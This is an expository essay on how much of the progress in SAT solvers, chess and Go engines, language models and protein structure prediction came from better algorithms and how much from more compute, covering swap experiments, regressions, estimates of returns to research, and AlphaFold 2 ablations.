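One way to divide the credit is to compare the best solver for each combination of software and hardware. In the first version, the best old solver on the old machine solved 73 problems. New software alone raised that to 106, new hardware alone to 93, and both together to 195. Of the 122 extra problems, software alone accounts for 33 and hardware alone for 20, and the remaining 69 were gained only by changing both.

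Credit for those 69 problems depends on which upgrade comes first. If the software is upgraded first, it gets credit for 33 problems and the hardware for the next 89. In the opposite order, hardware gets 20 and software 102. Averaging the two orders gives software 67.5 and hardware 54.5, or 55% and 45%.

With the corrected figures, the best counts become 43, 105, 105 and 188. Software alone and hardware alone each add 62 problems, only 21 more need both, and the two get equal averaged credit. Grasp's unreliable 73 had made the old software on the old machine look much stronger than it was, which hid most of the gain from either upgrade alone.

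The same data support other divisions:

| What counts as old and new | Old, old | New software only | New hardware only | Both | Software's averaged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best solver, first version | 73 | 106 | 93 | 195 | 55% |
| Best solver, corrected | 43 | 105 | 105 | 188 | 50% |
| Problems that any of the three solvers solved, corrected | 53 | 124 | 134 | 198 | 47% |
| SATO (2000) as the old solver, corrected | 17 | 105 | 19 | 188 | 75% |
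| Knuth's DPLL and CDCL solvers, corrected | 6 | 30 | 6 | 98 | 63% |

The choice of old solver matters most. All three old solvers in the corrected version date from 2003, when clause learning had already taken over, so the 50% figure leaves out the most important idea in the field. SATO, a DPLL-based solver from 2000, solved 17 problems on an old machine and 19 on one 20 years newer.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth made the comparison cleaner by writing solvers from different eras in one uniform style, without special hardware tricks. His plain DPLL solver solved six problems on both the old machine and the new one, while his CDCL solver, which uses clause learning, went from 30 to 98. Two decades of hardware progress did not help DPLL solve more of these problems, because a machine several times faster gets only slightly further into a search that grows exponentially. Clause learning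 allowed the solver to benefit from the faster machine, and an averaged percentage does not express that relationship well.

New software can also depend on new hardware. MapleSat19 won the main solver competition of 2019, but on the 1999 machine it solved only 72 problems, fewer than either Forklift or siege solved on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues could not firmly explain this but suspected that its developers had tuned it to modern processors with large caches, which would be the kind of adaptation that Christiano wanted to separate out in chess.

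The experiment used a single set of problems, selected partly to suit the old machine. Many recent competition problems are too large to run on a computer from 1999, and leaving them out probably hides some of the newer solvers' advantage. But the problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used this set for tuning, which favours the newer solvers. The new solvers on the new machine solved 184 to 188 of the 200 problems, so the test could hardly show any further gain from combining new solvers with new hardware.

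Every run used one core and at most 512 megabytes of memory, although the new machine had 128 gigabytes. The test therefore measures the progress of single cores and leaves out any gains from more cores or memory. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, which is the most their results support. Two years later, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues cited the same experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", but the corrected numbers don't support that stronger claim.

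### Thirty years of winners on one machine

To remove hardware from the comparison, Biere and colleagues repaired the code of winning solvers going back to 1992 and ran them all on identical machines from 2016, with 5,000 seconds per problem. They were testing a claim by Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, the inventors of Grasp, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. On six sets of competition problems, from 2002 to 2022, newer solvers consistently solved more. Most years brought little improvement, but there was a jump every three to five years.

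Exact counts appear in a later presentation, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024). These are some of the results on the 400 problems from 2022:

| Solver | What was new or distinctive | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | Better choice of variables in DPLL | 14 |
| Grasp (1997) | Clause learning | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | Watched literals, cheap choice of variables | 47 |
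| BerkMin (2003) | More weight on recent conflicts | 77 |
| MiniSat (2005) | Shorter learned clauses, leaner code | 135 |
| SatElite-GTI (2005) | MiniSat with preprocessing | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | Preprocessing built into the solver | 190 |
| Lingeling (2014) | Advanced inprocessing | 205 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | Separate modes for finding solutions and ruling them out | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | Local search, more aggressive simplification | 276 |
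| Kissat-MAB (2021) | More stable choice of variables | 284 |

Grasp introduced clause learning, the most important idea on the list, but solved half as many problems as the DPLL solver from 1992. Its rule for choosing variables took a lot of computation at every step. Clause learning became useful on a large scale only when Chaff made each step fast, so a swap experiment run with Grasp alone would not have shown the value of clause learning.

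The causes of the jumps are also less certain than their dates. Biere and colleagues place one around the introduction of preprocessing in 2005 and 2006. But MiniSat solved 135 of the 2022 problems without the preprocessor, and only 13 more with it. On the 2023 problems, the two versions tied at 110. Most of the leap from BerkMin's 77 therefore seems to have come from MiniSat itself. Biere and colleagues credit the later jump to a combination of changes, including periodically resetting the values the solver tries first and adding local search, which starts from a complete assignment and flips variables to reduce the number of failed clauses.

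The four researchers are open about the weaknesses of their study. All of them had either entered solvers in the competitions or helped to run them, so they had an interest in finding progress. Developers also test new ideas on earlier competition problems, and several winners were modified versions of the previous year's winner. This gradual selection resembles the testing behind Stockfish, and it probably exaggerates how well a solver will do on unfamiliar problems. One study they cite tested solvers inside a larger optimisation procedure and found that the winners from 2016 to 2020 improved on MiniSat for only two families of problems.

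The choice of problems can even put an older solver ahead of a newer one. On the 2023 set, a version of CaDiCaL from 2019 solved 256 problems, while the overall winner of 2022 solved 232. The 2023 winner solved 285. It used bounded variable addition, which introduces a new variable to replace many clauses with fewer. Biere and colleagues note that competing teams supply many of the problems and had arguably submitted ones that suited such methods.

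### What more cores buy

The Time Leap Challenge left out parallel computing, which the annual SAT Competition tests in separate tracks. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by SAtRes, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology research group that develops the parallel solver Mallob, gives that year's winning results.

| Track | Cores | Time limit per problem | Maximum core-seconds | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
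| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

From the first row to the last, the compute allowance grows 32-fold and the number of solved problems grows by 9%. Users get their answers sooner, since the 800 cores had a twenty-fifth of the time. But extra cores seem to help little with problems that a good solver cannot solve on one core.

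The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The tracks probably used the same problems, since SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* invited problems for all of them together and SAtRes compares the three counts directly, but neither source confirms it. The machines differed. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* also required main-track solvers to supply a checkable proof whenever they declared a problem unsatisfiable, and they list no such requirement for the parallel track. Mallob was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. The 2025 results still point the same way. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists sequential and parallel solvers under a single set of 400 problems. The sequential winner solved 327 in 5,000 seconds, and the parallel winner solved 337 in 1,000.

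Clause learning is one reason for the small return. When a solver divides a problem among many cores, some may search regions that a clause learned on another core would have ruled out. The cores can share learned clauses, as Mallob's do, but sharing takes time, and each new clause changes what is worth searching next.

In 2026 the winners of all three tracks also used Satsuma, a program for symmetry breaking. If swapping two parts of a problem leaves it unchanged, making the same swap in a candidate solution produces an equivalent candidate, and the solver needs to examine only one of the two. Problems with many interchangeable parts have an enormous number of equivalent candidates. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti et al., 2026) describes how Satsuma adds clauses that exclude these duplicates, simplifies the formula, and then looks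 for symmetries in the simplified version. The runner-up in the parallel track solved 282 problems, only six more than the winner on a single core. Much of Mallob's lead in that track therefore probably came from its design, including Satsuma, rather than from the 32 cores.

Schreiber and colleagues say that people wrote Mallob without code from autonomous AI systems. The 2026 competition had separate categories for solvers that AI had written or tuned, and *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tests how well coding agents can write solvers.

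### A theorem from a 200-terabyte search

Massive parallel search has nonetheless settled mathematical questions that people could not. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

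The numbers up to 7,825 can be divided into two groups in 2^7825 ways, or about 10^2355. Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable, true for one group and false for the other. Each triple then needs two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the three variables to be true, and the other requires at least one to be false.

The solver can ignore numbers that belong to no triple, which leaves 6,494 variables. A number that belongs to only one triple can be placed last, because it can always go into whichever group splits its triple. The solver can therefore ignore that triple too, which may leave other numbers in only one triple. Repeating this step left 3,745 variables. Since the two groups are interchangeable, Heule and colleagues also assigned 2,520, the number in the most remaining triples, to one group, which halved the remaining search.

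That still left about 10^1127 assignments. Cube-and-conquer, the method that handled them, combines two kinds of solver. A look-ahead solver tests how much each possible choice would simplify the formula and uses the best choices to split the problem into a million parts, called cubes. It then splits each cube again, producing billions of smaller problems in total. A CDCL solver works through each cube's smaller problems in sequence, carrying over what it has learned. Look-ahead is good at choices that affect the whole problem, while CDCL is fast once a short proof of impossibility exists. Heule and colleagues report that the combination beat either method alone, and that look-ahead rules designed for this problem were important.

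The computation took about two days on 800 cores, or roughly four years of work for a single core. It ruled out 10^1127 assignments by solving only a few billion subproblems. People supplied the encoding, the simplifications and the rules for splitting the problem, and without these no existing computer could have finished.

The solvers also wrote a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked step by step. The proof is a series of added and deleted clauses. For most additions, the checker assumes the new clause is false and confirms that unit propagation leads to a contradiction. Anyone can repeat the check by rebuilding the proof from a 68-gigabyte file.

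The theorem is therefore as certain as the checker, but Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. By contrast, a computer can confirm the division for 7,824 in a second. The larger proof gives no reason why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number. Heule and colleagues conjectured that a similar limit exists for any number of groups above two, which their computation for two groups does not settle.

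## Statistical estimates of how much computing power explains

A swap experiment needs old programs that still run and a task that has stayed the same, and few fields have both. Many more have records of past systems' performance and compute use, and researchers can fit a line through these records without running the old software. The line shows how performance varied with compute across different systems, whereas a swap experiment measures the effect of changing only the hardware or only the program.

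### Performance against computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from five fields and estimated how much performance rose with each tenfold increase in compute. The chess programs they studied run from one written for an IBM mainframe in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019, and their Go analysis starts in 1990. For protein structure prediction, in which a program works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of building blocks, they went through about 200 papers and found usable compute figures for only five systems.

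| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 0.88 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 0.49 |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33 °F smaller error | 0.94 |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 0.85 |

R² measures how closely the observations follow the fitted line. For the 31 chess programs, the sum of the squared distances between their ratings and the line is 12% of the sum of the squared distances between their ratings and the average, so R² is 0.88. Squaring the distances makes the line seem more accurate than it is. It still misses a typical program's rating by about 180 Elo points, roughly a third of the error from guessing the average every time.

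Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement in these fields, and that in most of them it mattered at least as much as all other factors together.

### Why a close fit does not measure compute's share

R² does not support that conclusion, because ideas improved over the same decades as computers and the regression contains no measure of ideas. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds a points to a chess program's rating, each year of new ideas adds b points, and compute grows tenfold every T years. Ratings then rise by

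a + bT

points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a regression on compute alone gives this whole sum as its slope. In chess, T is about seven years. If compute is worth 100 points per tenfold increase and ideas are worth 20 points a year, the slope is 240. It is also 240 if compute is worth 240 points and ideas are worth nothing. In both cases the programs lie on a straight line and R² is close to 1.

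The chess data resemble this example. The year alone predicts the logarithm of a program's compute with an R² of 0.88. Programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average. Dividing that gain by the yearly growth in the logarithm of compute gives about 270 points for every tenfold increase in compute, nearly the same as the regression estimate.

This is how chess can score 88% here even though the swap experiments found software at least as important as hardware. Between 2013 and 2021, home processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that speedup would account for 219 of the roughly 568 points gained. Even if the whole slope were the effect of compute, software would account for about three fifths of the progress in those years.

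Compute may still have caused most of the improvement in earlier decades. Deep Blue's team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, not far below 242. But the cost of the machines used for chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell while ratings kept rising, a change that a single line fitted to all 62 years doesn't show.

The measure of compute in chess also depends partly on software. Thompson and colleagues used positions searched per second, so more efficient code would count as more compute even on the same hardware. AlphaZero would appear to use very little compute, because it does far more arithmetic on each position and therefore searches fewer per second.

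### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

A new idea, Monte Carlo tree search, may explain why Go programs follow the line less closely. Chess programs could evaluate positions with a formula based mainly on the value of the pieces, but programmers never found a comparably good formula for Go. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made one unnecessary. To evaluate a position, the early programs played many games from it to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and counted how often each side won. AlphaZero later used the same search method, but with its network's estimate of the position in place of these random games, which are called playouts.

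The method soon brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board. A jump like this places newer programs well above older ones with similar compute, which scatters the points and lowers R². Thompson and colleagues did not test this explanation. Part of the gap between Go and chess comes from the choice of scale, since R² rose to 0.63 for Go and fell to 0.80 for chess when they used the logarithm of the rating. Their Go ratings are also rough because they inferred them from opponents' ranks and handicap stones.

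Monte Carlo tree search also gave Go developers more reason to buy computing power. In 2008 the developers of the Go program MoGo adopted the method and ran it on supercomputers, and spending on Go hardware reached its first peak. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports tests in which doubling the number of playouts added about 100 Elo points with the program unchanged, although the gain shrank with further doublings. The idea therefore caused some of the growth in compute, and a regression on compute alone attributes the resulting gains to compute.

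### Testing the causal reading

Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading mainly with engineering experiments, an approach they admit is unorthodox. For example, the US weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to test whether a computer twice as fast would improve its forecasts. They add that organisations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines because they were convinced that compute helped. Both arguments show that compute improves performance, but not how much of the historical improvement it caused.

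To remove shared trends, Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in performance with changes in compute from one observation to the next. The relationship held up fairly well in Go, with a gain of 209 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, though R² fell to 0.24. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and R² fell to 0.03. They describe the relationship as statistically significant in every field, but the chess result misses the usual 5% threshold. The check probably understates compute's effect because it misses gains that come only after programmers have adapted to new hardware.

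The study's supplementary data on proteins come closer to a swap experiment. The team behind Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, gave the same program more compute to generate more candidate structures for each protein. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.3 points out of 100, compared with 6.7 points across five different systems. Those systems included both versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure prediction program, which differed from their predecessors in design as well as compute. (The study's text gives the 0.3-point gain as 3%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

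In the Rosetta test, where only compute varied, it explained most of the improvement on the hardest proteins (R² = 0.77), almost as large a share as in the comparison across systems. But the improvement was very small, and compute's effect was about a twentieth as large as in that comparison.

### A regression that makes room for ideas

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) address the missing measure of ideas in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analyzed the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Their regression includes training compute, release period and developer. The release period stands in for advances shared across the field, and the developer for methods that one company kept to itself. Because these factors overlap, the study averages each one's contribution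 over every order in which they can be added, as with the two upgrades in the SAT comparison.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models. The release period explained only 3–10%, depending on the set of models analyzed. Much of the rest was specific to individual models. Even after adjustment for developer and date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed about 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th to reach the same score.

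In the same regression, compute explains far more for the best models. It accounts for 77% of the leading model's score in the first period and 88% in the last. Compute for the top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, or about 12 doublings, while advances shared by the field were equivalent to a factor of 7.5, or about 3 doublings. Compute can therefore account for most of the progress at the frontier even though it explains only a third of the differences among models in general.

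The regression assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a method helps large models more than small ones, part of its benefit will look like a benefit of compute. The 88% attributed to compute is therefore probably too high if many of the important methods helped large models more.

### Subtracting hardware from total progress

Grace used a simpler method in 2013, estimating the total progress in a field and then subtracting what faster hardware alone would have achieved. The survey covered SAT solvers, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total.

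Subtracting the effect of hardware works only if that effect is known independently. Grace describes how David Levy and Monroe Newborn, two earlier writers on computer chess, tried to confirm that each extra ply of search was worth 200 Elo points by noting that the best programs had gained 200 points for every ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. But if hardware accounted for the whole gain, software had not improved at all in 11 years, which Grace found implausible. Treating the 242-point slope as the effect of compute alone repeats the mistake.

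The range of 50–100% is a rough judgement, since the fields differ widely and some had no usable figure. Solvers for mixed integer programming, which find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed about once a year, apparently on fixed hardware. For one kind of physics simulation used to study magnetism, a source that Grace quotes attributes a thousandfold speedup between 1970 and 1995 to hardware and a further ten-million-fold speedup to algorithms. The record for factoring grew by 5.5 digits a year while the computing time spent grew about ten-thousand-fold, and Grace could not separate the effect of more computing from that of better algorithms.

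Selection bias probably inflates some of these figures. The physics example comes from a report arguing for more spending on simulation, and Grace warns that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50–100% estimate "with low confidence" and has not updated it for developments since 2013.

### How much research an improvement takes

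None of these estimates takes account of how much research the ideas required. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, examine this with an equation from the economics of growth, known as a law of motion:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when a program needs half as much compute for the same result. The left side is the growth rate of A, I is the amount of research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate. A lower value means researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

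The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. For growth to stay steady, I^λ must rise in proportion to A^β, so research input must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles. That factor is 4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and about 1.4 if r is 2. Forecasters care especially whether r exceeds 1, because in simple models automated research could then keep accelerating.

A common shortcut estimates r, the return to research input, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while research input grew by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation, they found an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut's estimate is too high because it attributes all improvement to growth in input, even though software can improve while input stays constant. At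 an r of 0.83, input must grow 2.3-fold with each doubling of efficiency to maintain the pace of improvement, although the margin of error does not rule out an r of 1.

This estimate uses the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the Stockfish project's testing platform, as its input. It therefore measures the returns to more testing, itself a form of search, and does not account for the quality of the proposed changes. The neural network added in 2020 appears in the data as a sudden jump, which the statistical model treats as chance. Erdil and colleagues also warn that people may run more tests when progress already looks promising.

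The result also depends on how Elo points translate into compute. Erdil and colleagues used a formula in which doubling the speed adds 99 points. By that formula, the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in the project's own tests equal about an 80-fold reduction in compute, but hippke measured a reduction of about 32-fold. If the same correction applied throughout, r would fall to about 0.65.

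For four other fields they had only one growth figure each, and they used the number of people publishing papers as the input.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

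The SAT estimate is the highest and has the weakest basis. The abstract of the first Time Leap Challenge paper said that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that statement with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to get the estimate's own two-year doubling time. The statement was based on the experiment in which the researchers failed to check the solvers' answers.

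Counting authors also leaves out the compute they used for experiments. If that compute grew faster than the number of authors, as it probably did in computer vision, then total research input also grew faster than the number of authors, and the true r is lower than the estimate.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have used these tentative estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 for the returns to software research, citing Erdil and colleagues on fields that include computer vision and chess, though their estimate for chess was 0.83. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues caution that the data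 behind this analysis are limited.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, propose a fuller measure of research input. It combines growth in the number of researchers, in compute for experiments and in compute for running AI systems that assist with research, weighting each by its share of spending. They found no public data on how much companies spend on the third.

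Efficiency growth is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the early stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all improvements together. Their figures for staff and chips suggest that research input may have roughly tripled each year. By the shortcut method, this range of efficiency estimates would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

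## Protein structure prediction: what happens when parts of the system are removed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape largely determined by their sequence. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but working out a single shape in the laboratory takes months to years. For more than 50 years they have tried to compute the shape from the sequence instead. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so at close to experimental accuracy for most of the proteins in a blind test. The regression on compute included only five such systems, but ablations of AlphaFold 2, which test it with parts removed, give more detail about what those parts contributed.

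### Why a protein cannot try every shape

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has far too many possible shapes for it to find the right one by trial and error. If each of 100 amino acids can sit in three positions relative to its neighbours, the protein has 3^100 possible shapes, about 5 × 10^47. Trying them all at ten trillion shapes a second would take more than 10^27 years, yet many small proteins fold in well under a second.

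Something must therefore guide the folding. If the forces between atoms favour the correct position even slightly at each link, the protein can settle one part at a time, just as someone can solve a combination lock digit by digit if it clicks at each correct one.

A simulation of protein folding has to follow the atoms as they move, but a program that only predicts the final shape can use any shortcut that gets the shape right. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape and does not show how the protein reaches it.

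Since 1994 a contest called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested predictors every two years. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The usual score is the global distance test, or GDT. It lays the predicted shape over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

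GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who has competed in CASP, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, predictions with roughly the right overall fold about 50, and accurate folds about 70. Scores above 90 also require the small details to be right.

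### Rosetta, Folding@home and Anton

Before AlphaFold, several groups used very large amounts of computing to predict protein structures. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, was for years among the best predictors for proteins unlike any with a known structure. It divides the sequence into short overlapping pieces and looks up the shapes that similar pieces take in known proteins. It then swaps these shapes in and out at random, keeping changes that improve an energy score and occasionally accepting one that worsens it to avoid getting stuck. A full run repeats this thousands of times and picks from the results.

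This is guided search, since the fragments limit each piece to shapes that occur in nature. In 2005 Baker's group reported errors below 1.5 ångströms for some proteins of fewer than 85 amino acids, and said that sampling shapes was the main obstacle to doing this consistently. But in the Rosetta@home data, extra sampling helped little with the hardest proteins.

Folding@home, which Vijay Pande started at Stanford University in 2000, simulates the folding itself on volunteers' computers. Each step of a simulation covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Each step depends on the one before, so a single long simulation is hard to divide among machines. Folding@home instead runs thousands of short simulations and combines them statistically. By 2010 this method had reproduced the folding of a 39-amino-acid protein that takes about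 a millisecond to fold. In 2020, when the pandemic brought in new volunteers, the project passed 10^18 operations a second, more than any supercomputer of the time. Biologists have learned a good deal from it about how proteins move, but it never became a general method for predicting structures.

D. E. Shaw Research built Anton, a supercomputer whose chips do little except calculate the forces between atoms. In 2010 Anton simulated a small protein for a full millisecond, about 100 times longer than anyone had managed before. A year later it folded 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, starting from unfolded chains and using only physics.

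The simulations were less successful with larger proteins. In 2012 the company's researchers took approximate models of 24 proteins from CASP and simulated each for at least 100 microseconds to see whether the models would settle into the correct shape. Most drifted away from it. The researchers concluded that the main limit was the accuracy of the formula for the forces. A faster computer could not have corrected that, because the formula scored wrong shapes as better than the correct one.

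The CASP results from these years also suggest that more computing power alone was not enough. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi describes about ten years of almost no progress on the hardest category of proteins before 2012. Computers became many times faster over the same period.

### Reading contacts from related sequences

Progress resumed when researchers found a way to read a protein's shape from its evolution. Different species carry versions of the same protein that have nearly the same shape but differ in many amino acids. Suppose two positions touch, with a large amino acid at one and a small one at the other. A mutation that puts a large amino acid in both places makes them collide, and the damage may persist until a second mutation shrinks its partner. Positions in contact therefore tend to change together, which biologists call coevolution. In this invented example,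 positions 12 and 47 probably touch, while position 30 varies independently:

| Species | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | small | small |
| B | small | small | large |
| C | large | large | small |
| D | small | large | large |

Real analyses use alignments, tables that line up hundreds or thousands of related sequences. Attempts in the 1990s failed because their statistics were too simple to separate direct contacts from indirect ones. If position 12 touches 47 and 47 touches 80, then 12 and 80 will also vary together without touching. Around 2011 several academic groups solved this by fitting statistical models to all positions at once.

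A known contact between two positions in a protein shrinks the search space much as a learned clause does in a SAT solver. The program can rule out every shape that keeps the two positions apart without generating any of them. In a sense, mutation and natural selection had already tested the variants over hundreds of millions of years, and the sequence databases contained the survivors.

Researchers then used neural networks to interpret these patterns better. The first AlphaFold, which won at CASP in 2018, predicted distances between amino acids, while most earlier programs had predicted only whether two of them touched. It had 21 million parameters and learned from roughly 29,000 proteins, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. For each pair of amino acids, it gave a probability for every distance in a range, and DeepMind's team turned these probabilities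 into a smooth energy surface specific to each protein.

The better score made most of the sampling unnecessary. The team began by assembling fragments, as Rosetta does, but AlQuraishi reports that halfway through the contest they found they could use gradient descent on the surface instead, with equally good results.

AlQuraishi judged the 2018 result to be about twice the usual progress between contests. He attributed roughly half of the improvement to a few simple ideas, such as using the whole distribution of distances, and half to the sophisticated engineering of the network. He also doubted that the team would have found the simple ideas without the staff and computers to try many complicated ones first. This split is a competitor's informed guess and isn't based on an ablation.

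### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind replaced the entire system for the 2020 contest. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a single network that turns an alignment into a finished structure, so training can adjust every part to reduce the error in the final shape.

The program first searches databases for sequences related to the protein's and aligns them. It may also look up known structures of similar proteins. From these it builds two tables of numbers. One, the alignment representation, has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid in the protein. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of amino acids, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries.

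A series of 48 blocks, together called the Evoformer, then updates both tables. In each block, patterns in the alignment alter the pair entries, and the pair entries influence which columns of the alignment the network compares next. Earlier programs reduced the alignment to summary statistics at the start, but AlphaFold 2 uses it repeatedly, and an early estimate of the structure can change how the network weights the evolutionary evidence.

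Triangle updates keep the pair entries consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. AlphaFold 2 updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. Across all pairs in a protein of 300 amino acids, that means about 27 million combinations. The network has to learn how the sides of a triangle constrain one another, because AlphaFold 2 does not enforce the rule. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi concludes more generally that building geometry into how information flows through the network worked better than imposing it as a mathematical constraint, which many groups, including his own, had tried.

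The structure module converts the tables into 3D positions. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, then moves and rotates them over eight rounds. An operation called invariant point attention lets the pieces affect one another according to their positions, and gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated.

The network then feeds its output back in as input and repeats the calculation up to three times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. Each pass has 48 blocks, so they could extract a provisional structure at 192 stages over four passes. For some proteins the predicted shape settled within the first few stages, but for one difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, whole sections kept rearranging until nearly the end.

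Training also included a step called self-distillation. An early version of AlphaFold 2 predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences with unknown structures, and the team kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from experiments. The new network was given less of each alignment than the old one, so it could not simply reproduce the earlier predictions.

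AlphaFold 2's median GDT score at CASP was 92.4. By AlQuraishi's count it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and only five of its predictions scored below 70. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group.

### What the ablations found

The clearest figures concern the data that AlphaFold 2 uses when it makes a prediction. Jumper and colleagues repeated the predictions for the contest proteins without two of the sequence databases, both rich in data from soil, seawater and other environmental samples.

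| Databases removed | Loss in mean GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD (2.2 billion sequences) | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| Both | 6.1 |

The losses from removing each database separately add up to 1.1 points, but removing both loses 6.1 points, because each database contains much of the information the network needs from the other. Averaging over the two orders of removal, as in the SAT comparison, attributes 2.9 points to BFD and 3.2 to MGnify. These figures are means across proteins, most of which hardly changed, while a few lost more than 20 points.

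Accuracy shows a similar threshold in the number of related sequences. It falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment mainly to find roughly the right shape early on, and can then refine that shape without much further help from it. If so, coevolution solves Levinthal's problem by leading the network to a roughly correct shape, which the network then refines using what it has learned about protein structure.

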